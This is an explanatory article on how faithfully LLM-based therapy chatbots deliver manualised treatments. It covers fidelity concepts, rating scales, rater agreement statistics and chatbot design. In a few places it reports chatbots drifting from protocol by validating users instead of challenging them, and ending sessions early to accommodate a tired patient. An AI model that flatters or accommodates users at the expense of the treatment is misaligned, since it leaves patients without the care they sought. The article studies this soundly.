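# Can an AI chatbot faithfully deliver a structured psychological treatment, and how is its fidelity rated?

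## What it means to deliver a treatment faithfully

Treatment fidelity is the degree to which a therapist delivers a psychological treatment as its manual intends. Researchers developed the idea for human therapists, largely so they could trust the results of clinical trials, and they usually judge fidelity by comparing recordings of sessions with the manual. They now apply the idea to chatbots that run on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Some of these chatbots lead people through structured treatments for depression or anxiety with no therapist in the conversation. Most published tests used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, OpenAI models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the age of the model matters when interpreting every result.

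Behavioural activation is a treatment for depression that plans rewarding activities and tracks their effect on mood. Suppose a young woman tells a chatbot delivering it that she has stopped seeing friends and spends her evenings in bed. The chatbot replies that this sounds exhausting and that many people with depression withdraw in the same way, then asks what she used to enjoy. She says swimming. The chatbot calls this a lovely idea, proposes Saturday at ten, congratulates her on reaching out and says goodbye. Its replies are kind and well phrased, but it skipped a step in the protocol. Before saying goodbye, it should have discussed what might stop her from going, such as a bad night's sleep, and what she would do then.

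Kuhlmeier (2026) points out in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* that a chatbot can use the language of therapy fluently without delivering the treatment.

### Manuals, and why trials check them

A treatment manual sets out which steps a therapist takes, in what order and with what content. A treatment that has one is called a manualised treatment, or protocol. One example is Coping Cat, a form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for anxious children and teenagers. CBT is a structured talking treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. *Adapting CBT for youth anxiety* (Kendall, Ney and colleagues, 2023) gives Coping Cat's standard length as 16 sessions of 50 minutes. The therapist teaches the child how anxiety works and how to notice and check an anxious thought. Kendall and colleagues consider the most critical part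 to be exposure, in which the child ranks feared situations and then faces them, from easiest to hardest.

Before each exposure, the child agrees to the task. The child and therapist then set a goal concrete enough to check, such as talking to a stranger for four minutes rather than "doing a good job." The child predicts what will happen, and afterwards the two compare the prediction with what happened.

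If a trial of such a programme finds no benefit, the treatment may not work, or the children may never have received it. Without a record of what the therapists did, nobody can tell which. People may then discard a treatment that might have helped, when the fault lay in the delivery. Some researchers call this mistake a "Type III error", as Rixon, Baron and colleagues (2016) note in *Methods used to address fidelity of receipt in health intervention research*. Good results are also hard to interpret without such a record. *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions*, a guide to trials in chronic pain, points out that therapists may have added their own material or dropped parts of the protocol, in which case the benefit may have little to do with the treatment named in the paper's title.

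What happens in therapy sessions can differ widely from what the manual prescribes. Kendall and colleagues describe a trial with 48 young people in community clinics, where only 52% of the CBT group attended all 16 sessions and only 59% took part in exposures, the most important part of the treatment. The group's outcomes looked comparable to those of earlier trials, but the trial is a poor test of the manual because so many patients never did exposures.

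For a long time, most researchers did not check whether treatments were delivered as intended. *A new tool to assess treatment fidelity* reviewed 342 articles from ten years of research on health behaviour. Only 35% reported using a treatment manual, and 27% reported checking whether providers followed the protocol. The other measure it covered was maintaining providers' skills, and 54% of articles reported none of the three.

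### Adherence, competence and differentiation

Adherence is whether the therapist carried out the prescribed steps and avoided the forbidden ones. Competence is how skilfully the therapist carried out the prescribed steps for the particular patient. Fairburn and Cooper (2011), in *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training*, compare this distinction to the difference between selecting the right surgical procedure and performing it well.

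A chatbot can easily show adherence without competence. Suppose the chatbot had asked the young woman what might stop her from swimming, she had answered that the nearest pool closed last year, and the chatbot had congratulated her on thinking ahead. It would pass on adherence because it included the step, but its competence would be very poor because it did nothing to help her around the obstacle.

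Differentiation is whether an observer could tell a session of the treatment from a session of another treatment. It matters most when a trial compares two therapies. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* gives the example of borderline personality disorder, for which at least four treatment models have had some success in trials, each with its own account of why it works. A comparison between two of them means little if the therapists on both sides do much the same thing. Fairburn and Cooper treat differentiation as part of adherence, since keeping a treatment distinct mostly means leaving out elements that don't belong to it. Differentiation is still a concern for chatbots, because a language model has learned from text about many schools of therapy and can produce the techniques of any of them.

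Fairburn and Cooper would drop the distinction between adherence and competence in everyday practice. They argue that patients need the right things done well, so a high score on one matters little if the other is low. That is fair from the patient's side, but the distinction is still useful to anyone trying to fix a chatbot, because a missing step and a step done badly are different faults and probably need different fixes.

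### From the design of a treatment to the patient's daily life

So far, this section has treated fidelity as a matter of what happens within a session. A workgroup of the Behavior Change Consortium, under the US National Institutes of Health, took a broader view. *Enhancing treatment fidelity in health behavior change studies* (Bellg, Resnick and colleagues, 2004) groups the workgroup's recommendations under five components that researchers still use.

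| Component | Question to settle | In the swimming example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Do the theory, content and amount of treatment fit together on paper? | The protocol includes a step on obstacles |
| Training | Have the providers learned the treatment, and do they keep up the skill? | Developers write, test and revise the chatbot's instructions |
| Delivery | Did the session contain what the protocol specifies? | The chatbot skipped the step on obstacles |
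| Receipt | Did the patient understand the treatment? | She can explain why swimming might lift her mood |
| Enactment | Does the patient do what the treatment taught? | She goes on Saturday and notes how she feels |

Training is the part of treatment fidelity that applies least well to a chatbot. The nearest equivalent to training a therapist in a workshop is the work developers put into the chatbot's instructions.

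The line between receipt and enactment is unclear. The consortium counts performing a skill within the session as receipt, though calling it enactment is at least as natural, since the patient is already doing what the therapist taught. *Fidelity considerations in translational research* reports that Gearing and colleagues, after reviewing 30 years of literature, kept the other four components but moved enactment under efficacy, because a therapist can deliver everything faithfully to a patient who remains unable or unwilling to use it. Receipt gets little attention in practice. Rixon and colleagues found 168 papers that cited the consortium's framework and reported on fidelity, but only 33 of them addressed receipt.

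### How human therapists keep to a protocol, and how they drift

Trials take steps to ensure that therapists deliver a treatment faithfully. In *The POSE study*, which compares two treatments for panic, therapists attend workshops before the first patient joins and can attend more each year. Each therapist treats a training case on video under supervision, and a second experienced supervisor rates the recordings for adherence. Recording and supervision continue throughout the trial.

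Ordinary training is less thorough. Fairburn and Cooper describe a workshop lasting 90 minutes to two days, then supervised practice for the minority who can get it. Few trainees see the whole treatment, which Fairburn and Cooper compare to a surgeon learning an operation without watching one. They also criticize how clinicians rate recordings. Raters score few sessions because scoring takes time. The therapist often chooses which sessions to submit, and the rater is often a supervisor who already has an opinion of the therapist. Chatbots remove part of this problem because the software can log every session and a researcher can sample the logs at random, though someone still has to read them.

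Even after training in a treatment, therapists may stop delivering it. The psychologist Glenn Waller called this therapist drift and, in *Evidence-based treatment and therapist drift* (2009), described it as a move from "doing therapies" to "talking therapies". Waller and Turner (2016), in *Therapist drift redux*, define it as failing to deliver a treatment properly despite having the training and resources to do so.

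In a school programme for children with nightmares from war, counsellors followed the session structure and found the protocol easy to use, but still drifted from the treatment. *Treating war- and conflict-related nightmares in children and youth* reports that early fidelity checks found counsellors had softened or left out the exposure to the memories behind the nightmares. Some had decided that the pupils were not ready or did not need it, and others were unsure how and when to do it. The checks relied on interviews with the counsellors themselves, so they may have understated the problem. Drift was also common in CBT for people who had been violent to their partners, where *Therapist Drift from CBT is Associated with Substance Use Among IPV Offenders* classified 40.3% of sessions as high-drift.

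Waller and Turner think trained therapists do this mainly because they are anxious. In eating disorders, for instance, more anxious clinicians are less likely to ask patients to keep diaries or eat to a schedule. The psychologist Paul Meehl used the phrase "spun-glass theory of the mind" for the fear that a patient will break if the therapist asks for any change. Being nice briefly relieves both therapist and patient, but the patient's problem remains.

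Therapists can also justify drifting from a treatment by telling themselves that their relationship with the patient is what heals. Waller and Turner cite two meta-analyses in which the strength of the relationship correlated with outcome at 0.22 and 0.26, which means it accounts for only about a twentieth of the variation between patients. They add that early improvement seems to strengthen the relationship. Supervisors cannot be relied on to catch the drift, because they rate their own trainees more generously than independent judges do.

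*Challenging rigidity in Anorexia (treatment, training and supervision)* dissents. It objects to the habit of blaming therapists or families for failed treatments, and suggests that applying a manual strictly may cause some of the failures.

The swimming exchange looks a good deal like human drift, because the chatbot offered encouragement instead of asking an awkward question. But a chatbot has no anxiety to relieve, and its departures from a protocol have other causes.

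### Scripted and generative chatbots

The first therapy chatbots could stray little from the treatment as designed. Woebot, which launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, ran mainly on a decision tree, so a user's answer led to one of a fixed set of branches. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, the report of an early trial, records that the program introduced itself as closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person. According to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, the software matched patterns in users' messages to the most relevant therapist-approved reply. Kuhlmeier notes that scripted chatbots of this sort have reduced depressive symptoms, but that users can find them rigid and repetitive. Woebot's makers retired the app in 2025, a decision that *Toward a Living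 Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* attributes partly to uncertain regulation and partly to a wider preference for generative systems.

A generative chatbot instead uses a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. The model composes each reply one fragment at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice of each fragment, so the same message can get different replies. The developer doesn't write these replies in advance, but does write the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. In Kuhlmeier's chatbot, the system prompt lists seven phases of a behavioural activation session, caps each message at 30 words and requires a referral to emergency services if the user discloses suicidal thoughts. Such a prompt is closer to a manual than to a script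 because it influences every reply without fixing the wording.

Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Artificial Users and Psychotherapist Assessment*, an earlier account of the same project, explain that clinicians can review a scripted chatbot once, before release, because they can read all its messages and paths. With a generative chatbot, they can read only the conversations that have already taken place, and the next user may get something different. It makes sense to compare a generative chatbot with a human therapist, whose work also varies between patients and sessions.

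The team prepared 2,112 simulated patients, which are language models prompted to play a patient so that nobody vulnerable is at risk. Ten psychotherapists had time to assess only 48 conversations, about one for every 44 simulated patients, and any of those conversations might have gone differently on a second run.

A careful prompt therefore proves little by itself, and someone has to check what the system said. Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built a GPT-4o voice assistant for older adults, argue in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* that the design of a generative system cannot establish its fidelity, because the treatment takes shape only during the conversation.

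### Flexibility within fidelity

Judging fidelity by what the chatbot said requires deciding how much variation to allow. No manual anticipates every patient, and a therapist who merely recited one would adhere to it but be of little use to the patient. Kendall and colleagues' principle of "flexibility within fidelity" separates the function of a component from its form. The function of teaching a child about anxiety is to help the child understand it, and different activities can do this. A young child might trace an outline of their body and draw in the butterflies and sweaty hands, while a teenager might prefer to tick symptoms on a list.

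A session can look very different from what the manual describes while the therapist still aims at the same change. *Integrating cognitive behavioral therapy into music therapy methods* (Head and Vasquez, 2025) describes a nurse with panic attacks who worked on self-critical thoughts by rewriting song lyrics. A single case cannot show that the method works in general.

The principle is harder to apply to exposure. If a child who has agreed to talk to a stranger for four minutes becomes too distressed, Kendall and colleagues would let the therapist cut the goal to two, following the rule "back up but not back down". Waller and Turner list smaller steps in exposure among the signs of drift. Both can be right, since the same adjustment may keep a frightened child in the situation long enough to learn from it, or may spare everyone the discomfort and teach the child that escape works. A rater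 has to judge whether the child still faced the fear and found out whether the prediction came true, because the number of minutes doesn't show which of these happened.

A rater therefore cannot simply search a chatbot's transcript for set phrases. A generative system can word the question about obstacles to suit a 15-year-old or a 29-year-old, and it can ask earlier than planned if the user brings up a problem unprompted. Neither change breaks fidelity, but leaving the question out does. Raters can make this distinction only if they know beforehand which components are core, and more is known about that in some areas than in others. Kendall and colleagues cite 75 studies of CBT for anxious young people in which more exposure during sessions went with larger effects. Head and Vasquez, working in a newer area, acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish which adaptations are effective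 there.

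## The scales clinicians use and how far raters agree

Raters usually use a published scale to judge whether a session contained the core of a treatment and how well the therapist delivered it. The most widely used scale for CBT is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck, the founder of cognitive therapy, wrote in 1980. The CTRS is a rubric that describes what earns each score. It was written for human therapists, but researchers now also apply it to chatbots.

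### The CTRS and its revisions

Raters score each of the 11 items on the CTRS from 0 to 6. Six items cover general skills: setting an agenda, asking for feedback, understanding the patient, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration and pacing. The other five cover CBT itself: guided discovery (asking questions that let patients reach their own conclusions), focusing on key thoughts or behaviours, strategy for change, application of techniques, and homework.

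The Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021) describes only the even scores, and raters use the odd numbers for sessions that fall in between. On the agenda item, a therapist who sets no agenda gets a 0, one who sets a vague agenda gets a 2, and one who agrees with the patient on specific problems to work on gets a 4. For a 6, the therapist must also set priorities, fit the agenda to the time available and follow it.

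Two of the items cover the choice of a technique and its use separately. "Strategy for change" covers whether the plan looks promising, regardless of how well the therapist carried it out. "Application of techniques" covers how skillfully the therapist used a technique, even if it was wrong for the problem. A chatbot that expertly helped a patient question an unimportant thought could score well on application and poorly on strategy.

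The maximum total is 66, and the usual benchmark for competence is 40, which is demanding for ordinary therapists. In *The Structure of Competence*, Goldberg, Baldwin and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,264 ratings of therapists from community agencies who were learning CBT. The average total was 31. Session averages rose from about 20 before the training to 38.8 at the six-month follow-up, still just under the benchmark.

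A group in Newcastle revised the scale. *Manual of the Revised Cognitive Therapy Scale (CTS-R)* (James, Blackburn and Reichelt, 2001) describes 12 items, again scored from 0 to 6, with new ones for drawing out the patient's emotions and behaviour. The scores correspond to six levels of competence, from incompetent to expert. A novice follows taught rules rigidly regardless of the situation, while an expert no longer needs rules. By this standard, a chatbot that rigidly follows its instructions could adhere perfectly to the protocol and still count as a novice. The Newcastle centre set its minimum standard at 36 out of 72, an average of 3 per item.

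The Beck Institute's own revision has a confusingly similar name, the *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised* (CTRS-R, 2022). Its 11 items are each scored from 0 to 3, and the pass mark is 22 out of 33. Raters first answer yes-or-no questions about what the therapist did. A therapist who did everything on an item's list gets 2, one who did only part of it gets 1, and a 3 requires further signs of skill. To interpret a "revised" CTRS score, readers therefore need to know which revision the raters used.

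### Scales for behavioural activation and motivational interviewing

The Quality of Behavioral Activation Scale (Q-BAS) is an unpublished 2012 instrument by Dimidjian and colleagues. Its 14 items, each scored from 0 to 6, cover components such as assessing mood, planning activities, explaining positive reinforcement and encouraging the patient to track how activities affect mood. A score of 3 or more counts as satisfactory. Kuhlmeier notes that researchers have applied this threshold to human therapists working in person and remotely.

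Motivational interviewing is a counselling style in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing. Its main fidelity instrument is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI). In version 4, raters give four global scores from 1 to 5 for empathy, partnership, encouraging the client to talk in favour of change, and softening talk against it. They also count what the counsellor does, including questions, affirmations, attempts to persuade, confrontations and reflections, which are statements that restate or build on what the client said. They use these counts to calculate ratios, such as reflections to questions. By the code's standards, one reflection per question is fair and two per question is good.

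Counts depend less on the rater's judgment than global scores do, but a reflection that opens up the conversation counts the same as one that only reorders the client's words. The code partly corrects for this by counting simple and complex reflections separately. Language models produce reflective sentences easily, so counts alone would probably overstate their skill.

### Averages, coverage and drift

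Researchers often report the average across a scale's items, which can hide an omission. Suppose a chatbot scores 6 on twelve of the fourteen Q-BAS items and 0 on the other two. Its mean is 5.14, far above the satisfactory mark of 3, even though it never delivered two of the components. If one of them was planning activities, the patient missed the main step of the treatment.

Pass marks based on totals have the same weakness. A therapist could pass the CTRS with 42 points by scoring 6 on seven items and 0 on the other four, and could reach the Newcastle standard by scoring 6 on half of the items and 0 on the rest. Real sessions are rarely so uneven, but a minimum score for each item prevents such passes. In the trial behind *Mental healthcare in paediatric epilepsy clinics*, therapists had to score at least 50% overall on the CTS-R and at least 2 on every item, which was the national standard.

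A checklist shows omissions more directly. Raters list the components that the protocol requires, mark which ones the session contained, and calculate coverage:

Coverage = required components delivered ÷ all required components

Coverage does not reveal whether the chatbot also did things it should not have done. For that, raters go through the transcript turn by turn and calculate a drift rate:

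Drift rate = chatbot turns that left the protocol ÷ all chatbot turns

Suppose the protocol in the swimming example has seven required components and the chatbot took 20 turns. It skipped only the discussion of obstacles, so its coverage is 6 ÷ 7, or 86%. It also ended the conversation too early, which Viranda and colleagues, who used both measures on their voice assistant, count as a form of drift, so the drift rate is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. The patient has no plan for a bad night's sleep despite the low drift rate, so the two figures need to appear together. Neither measures competence, meaning how skilfully the chatbot carried out the steps it did deliver, and Viranda and colleagues say they did not measure it.

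The drift rate also gives every departure the same weight, so a turn of small talk counts as much as a turn of bad medical advice. Either one raises the rate less in a long session than in a short one.

It can also be hard to decide which steps are required, because good therapists sometimes leave one out on purpose. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) used a 60-item checklist for CBT with people who have psychosis. Raters enter 0 if the therapist wrongly omitted an item, 1 if they appropriately included it, and 9 if they were right to omit it. Pillai and colleagues then recoded each 9 as 1. This is fair to a therapist who adapts the treatment sensibly, but the score no longer shows which steps took place. Calculating coverage from such a checklist therefore requires keeping the original codes.

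### Measuring agreement between raters

All these scores depend on the rater's judgment, so researchers usually ask a second person to rate some of the sessions independently. They then calculate how closely the two sets of scores match.

The simplest measure of agreement is the mean absolute error, also called the mean absolute difference, which is the average gap between the two raters' scores, regardless of which rater scored higher. It is easy to understand because it is in points on the scale, but it does not show whether the raters can tell a good session from a poor one. Two raters who give nearly every session a 4 will have a small error even if they paid no attention.

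The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) deals with this by comparing the disagreement between raters with the differences between sessions. It comes in several versions. The one called ICC(2,1) treats the raters as a sample from a larger pool of possible raters and describes how reliable a single rater's score is. It also requires the scores themselves to match. A rater who always scores one point higher than a colleague would have a perfect ordinary correlation with that colleague, but not a perfect ICC(2,1). The formula is:

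ICC(2,1) = (S − E) ÷ [S + (k − 1)E + k(R − E)/n]

Here n is the number of sessions and k the number of raters. S, R and E are mean squares, which are measures of spread from an analysis of variance. S reflects how much the sessions' average scores differ, R reflects how much raters differ in generosity, and E reflects the remaining disagreement. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement, and an ICC near 0 means the scores are almost useless for telling which session was better. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) uses a common set of labels: an ICC is excellent from 0.75, good from 0.60, moderate from 0.40 and poor below that.

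Cohen's kappa measures agreement on categories, such as "delivered" and "omitted", after subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance. For ordered scores, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. A gap of three points therefore counts nine times as much as a gap of one:

Weighted kappa = 1 − (observed mean squared difference ÷ mean squared difference expected by chance)

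The difference expected by chance is the average squared difference between each of the first rater's scores and each of the second rater's scores, even when the scores are from different sessions.

In the example below, raters A and B score two sets of four sessions on a single item from 0 to 6. Sessions in one set vary widely in quality, while those in the other are similar.

| Sessions | Rater A | Rater B | Mean absolute error | ICC(2,1) | Weighted kappa |
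|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 1, 1, 4, 5 | 2, 2, 5, 4 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Similar | 3, 3, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 5, 4 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

For the varied sessions, S is 6 and R and E are both 0.5, so the last term of the formula is zero. That leaves 5.5 ÷ 6.5, or 0.85. The mean squared difference is 1, compared with 5.125 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/5.125, or 0.80.

The raters disagree by exactly the same amounts on the similar sessions, but S falls to 0.67 and the difference expected by chance falls to 1.125. As a result, the ICC drops to 0.14 and kappa to 0.11. A low ICC can therefore mean either that the raters are unreliable or that the sessions hardly differ. This matters for chatbots because one model with one set of instructions may well produce similar sessions. If a study reports the mean absolute error alongside the ICC, readers can see which explanation is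 more likely.

### How far trained raters agree

Published figures for rater agreement on the CTRS vary a good deal. Goldberg and colleagues cite an ICC of 0.59 from 1986 and one of 0.84 from 2016. The later figure comes from a large training programme in Philadelphia that prepared its raters unusually thoroughly. Before starting, each rater had to score five recordings in a row within one point of a reference score on every item and agree with the reference on whether the total reached 40. The raters, all experts with doctorates, then met regularly to score the same recording and discuss their differences.

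Kühne, Meister and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable Are Therapeutic Competence Ratings?*, combined 20 coefficients from studies of several therapies and scales and found an average ICC of 0.82. This is usually labelled excellent, but the results varied widely between studies. The average also covers only total scores from face-to-face therapy with adults, so it is weak evidence that raters will agree about individual items in a chat transcript.

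Raters can agree far less on individual items than on the total score. *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version*, a study of a related CBT scale, reports generally good to excellent agreement on the overall score, but the ICC was only 0.12 for the item on summarizing during the session and 0.25 for the item on checking the patient's mood. Errors on separate items partly cancel out when the item scores are added. Someone deciding which part of a chatbot to repair needs the item scores, which are less reliable than the total.

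Raters have particular trouble agreeing on items about the relationship. Young and Beck (1980) reported in the *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual* that raters had difficulty agreeing on understanding and interpersonal effectiveness. Agreement on the relationship items was also low in the Norwegian study. Iftikhar and colleagues had three licensed psychologists use the CTRS to rate text sessions, some by human peer counsellors and some by an OpenAI model. Agreement was good on most items, but the ICC for interpersonal effectiveness in the human sessions was only 0.26. Small talk seems to have been one reason, since raters could see it as building trust or as wasting time. The scores also varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which by itself lowers an ICC.

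Young and Beck considered the halo effect the most serious problem among raters. A rater who likes the therapist tends to give high scores on everything. They also found that raters interpret the numbers in their own ways. The harshest gave a 1 to any unsatisfactory performance, while the most generous gave a 5 to a therapist who had merely tried hard. Their remedy was to base every score on the written descriptions, even if the total then conflicted with the rater's gut feeling.

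There is less evidence for chatbots, and agreement tends to be lower. Kuhlmeier had one clinician rate each of 48 chatbot sessions on the Q-BAS and an additional therapist rate 18 of them again. The ICC(2,1) for the session averages was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.80), and the mean absolute difference was 0.68 points. On a separate item for overall quality, weighted kappa was 0.63, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.85. Eighteen sessions are too few to tell whether agreement was excellent or close to chance. In the main ratings, licensed psychotherapists also gave scores that averaged about 0.7 points higher than those from trainees, though this difference could be due to chance. A half-point gap between two chatbots is therefore weak evidence of a real difference if different people rated them.

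Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, had two licensed CBT practitioners score 116 short conversations between simulated patients and various language models. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha ranged from 0.72 for pacing to 0.23 for guided discovery, with the application of CBT techniques at 0.35. When they later used CTRS scores to train a chatbot, they kept only the nine items with at least moderate agreement, which excluded guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques. Their reason is sound, since training on noisy scores achieves little. But the excluded items are central to CBT, and a chatbot could improve on the other nine while still lecturing its patients.

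Raters may agree more when they use simple yes-or-no checklists. The two experts who scored ten full therapy sessions for Pillai and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.71 over 600 judgments. Human therapists ran these sessions, though, and it is easier to judge whether a step took place than how well the therapist did it.

Averaging scores from several raters also improves reliability. In *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)*, the ICC for the total score was 0.76 for a single rater and 0.90 for the average of several. Studies sometimes report the ICC for averaged scores, which is a poor guide to reliability when only one person rates each session.

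### Rating a chatbot on a scale for therapists

Some items assume that the therapist has a voice and a body. A therapist earns a 6 for understanding on the CTRS partly through tone of voice and other non-verbal responses, and Young and Beck mention eye contact as a way of conveying warmth. Under the form's instructions, raters can work from a transcript and should use a general scale from "poor" to "excellent" when the descriptions don't fit. One rater may therefore score a text chatbot below 6 because it has no tone of voice, while another ignores that requirement. Both would be following the instructions, but their scores would differ for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

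Other items assume a course of treatment. To earn a 4 for homework, a therapist must have reviewed the previous assignment, which is impossible in a chatbot's only session. The problem is worse on the Beck Institute's CTRS-R because its lists are so specific. To score 2 on the relevant items, a therapist must link the agenda to the previous session, review the previous action plan, and, for pacing, hold a session of 40 to 60 minutes. A chatbot that delivers one ten-minute session can score at most 1 on each. If raters also insist on the gestures and expressions in the top descriptions for understanding and interpersonal effectiveness, it can score at most 2 on those. Even if it scored 3 on the remaining six items, its total would be 25 out of 33, only three points above the pass mark. A human therapist's first session would lose some of the same points, but few people would judge a therapist's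 competence on that session alone.

Researchers can drop such items or rewrite them, as Kuhlmeier did in adapting the Q-BAS, but the old thresholds then lose much of their meaning. A total of 40 on the CTRS describes competence over a full session with a human therapist, and nobody knows the equivalent score for the conversations Huang and colleagues studied, in which the chatbot spoke five times. Kuhlmeier acknowledges that no one has validated the Q-BAS threshold of 3 for chatbots and uses it only as a descriptive benchmark.

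Scores also depend on the patients. James and colleagues reserve the top marks on the CTS-R for therapists who show great skill, particularly with difficult patients, such as hostile or evasive ones. Researchers often test chatbots on simulated patients, who tend to be cooperative, so a rater who follows the CTS-R manual closely should hesitate to give a chatbot a 6 for handling them smoothly.

Raters may also know, or guess, that they are scoring a machine. Kuhlmeier told the clinicians beforehand that the therapist was a chatbot, but not that the patients were also simulated. Iftikhar and colleagues did not tell their psychologists which sessions came from a human, but an attentive psychologist could probably have guessed, because the human counsellors made small talk and spoke about their own lives while the model wrote long, formulaic replies. Through the halo effect, an opinion about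 chatbots could then raise or lower a rater's scores on every item. Asking raters after scoring to guess whether a human or a chatbot delivered each session would show how well the concealment worked.

In some studies, raters discuss each session and agree on a joint score. This can correct simple mistakes, such as a missed line in the transcript, but it can also conceal how much the raters disagreed. *Testing the Treatment Integrity of the Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully* concerns a talking treatment for people with advanced cancer. In a pilot with 26 recordings, the researchers looked at 15 items on which kappa had reached at least 0.40. The ICC was good for one item, moderate for ten and poor for four. After the pilot, the raters scored each session separately, compared their scores item by item, and resolved differences by going back to the recording. Readers can see from the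 published pilot figures how much disagreement lay behind the joint scores. If a chatbot study reports only consensus scores, readers can't tell how much the raters disagreed or whether one confident rater settled many of the scores. Publishing the independent scores from before the discussion would solve this with little extra work.

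## How a chatbot is made to follow a treatment manual

Developers can make a chatbot follow a manual by putting the manual in the model's instructions and relying on the model to follow it, or by writing ordinary program code that tracks the session and gives the model one step at a time. Most published systems fall between these two approaches. They differ mainly in what determines when a step is finished and whether anything can stop the model from moving on too early.

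### The whole manual in one prompt

Kuhlmeier's behavioural activation chatbot relies on its system prompt alone. The team started from Cady, an older rule-based chatbot, and worked with clinicians to turn its script into instructions for GPT-4o. The prompt has six components:

| Component | Content |
|---|---|
| Format instructions | Label each phase, complete the phases in order, and print a stop marker at the end |
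| Identity | An empathetic, encouraging, humorous and curious chatbot for young people with depressive symptoms |
| Constraints | The limit on message length, the emergency procedure and a polite refusal of off-topic requests |
| Task | Lead the user through seven phases to a personal activity plan |
| Phase instructions | A goal and completion criteria for each phase, with good and bad example dialogues |
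| Complete example | A full session that covers all seven phases |

The phases are introduction, psychoeducation (teaching the patient about depression and the treatment), finding activities, planning them, problem solving, positive reinforcement and closing. The team put the format instructions at both the beginning and the end of the prompt because models can stop following their instructions as a conversation gets longer.

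In early tests, the chatbot followed the protocol less closely and answered less consistently when it had more conversational freedom, so the developers settled on a fixed order. With the final prompt, it went through all seven phases in each of the 48 simulated sessions. But the model writes the phase labels itself, and they show only that it has moved to a new phase, not whether the previous phase achieved its purpose for the patient.

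Suppose the young woman who chose swimming now writes that Saturday at ten is fine, but she is tired and would like to stop. The software sends GPT-4o the full prompt, the conversation so far and her new message. In a single reply, the model has to detect that planning is finished, identify problem solving as the next phase, respond to her tiredness and stay under 30 words. Ideally, it labels the new phase and generates a question about what might keep her from the pool. But it could instead generate a goodbye message accepting that she has done enough for today, with the stop marker. The software would then end the session even though she has not discussed any obstacles, because nothing outside the model checks for this.

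*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) gives two reasons to expect such failures. First, models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows, particularly when the relevant one is in the middle of a long prompt. Second, the training that makes models sound empathetic also biases them towards agreement, so a model told to both validate and challenge the user tends to validate.

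### Prompts that describe how a therapist behaves

Some prompts describe a therapist's behaviour but not the order of a session. LLM4CBT, the system in *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025), gives GPT-4 a three-part prompt. One part sets the persona of a professional therapist. Another explains automatic thoughts, the quick thoughts that patients often don't notice, and the downward arrow technique, in which the therapist keeps asking what a thought would mean if it were true. The last part lists preferred behaviours, such as reflecting and normalizing the patient's experience "rather than providing a solution." The developers attach this last part to each new patient message.

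With this prompt, GPT-4 asked more questions and offered fewer solutions than without it. In one test, the model saw single patient messages without the earlier conversation, and in the other, it talked to a simulated patient for only four exchanges, so neither could show whether the behaviour would last through a session. The prompt also has no phases to complete, so it can improve the style of a conversation but doesn't ensure that the model covers the whole treatment.

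Describing good behaviour in the prompt seems to do little for newer models. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists to define ten therapeutic "moves", such as inquiry, challenge and skill building. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra play the therapist and compared the models' moves with those in transcripts of human therapists. The models asked too many questions and rarely explained how a problem works. Adding the ten definitions to the system prompt had little effect. Offering each move as a tool, a function the model calls by name before it writes its reply, roughly halved the average deviation from the human therapists. This may help because the model has to choose a move before it words the reply.

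Even with the tools, skill building made up at most 2% of moves in sessions that the models led. The models continued exercises that a human clinician had started but seldom started their own, which is a weakness in a system meant to deliver a manual. Matching the human mix of moves would not amount to fidelity either, because Baldo and colleagues present the human transcripts as a description of what clinicians do, not as a standard of good practice.

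### A second model that watches the session

In another design, one model talks to the patient and a second keeps time. Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, gave 65 young adults one session of CBT each with such a chatbot. Dolan (2026) explains in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that the second model ran in the background, tracked the elapsed time and the conversation, and guided the first from one phase to the next. The session moved from building a connection to working out the problem, then to an intervention and a polite ending, within 30 minutes.

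The second model doesn't reply to the patient, so it should be less likely to accommodate a tired patient by ending the session early. But it can only indicate which stage the session should be at. The first model still has to choose a suitable technique and use it well, and this chatbot struggled with that. Herbener told Dolan that such chatbots show promise in adhering to a CBT protocol but may have trouble adapting to different people.

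Menzel and colleagues split the work in a similar way in *overit*, a chatbot for people distressed by a breakup, but also used program code to control some of the process. Each time the user writes, the software makes two calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5. One call writes the reply, using a base prompt, the user's questionnaire answers, the conversation so far and the instructions for the current phase only. The other reads the last three exchanges and judges, yes or no, whether each of five milestones has been met, such as whether the user has voiced a core limiting belief (e.g. "I'm not good enough") and whether the conversation has challenged it.

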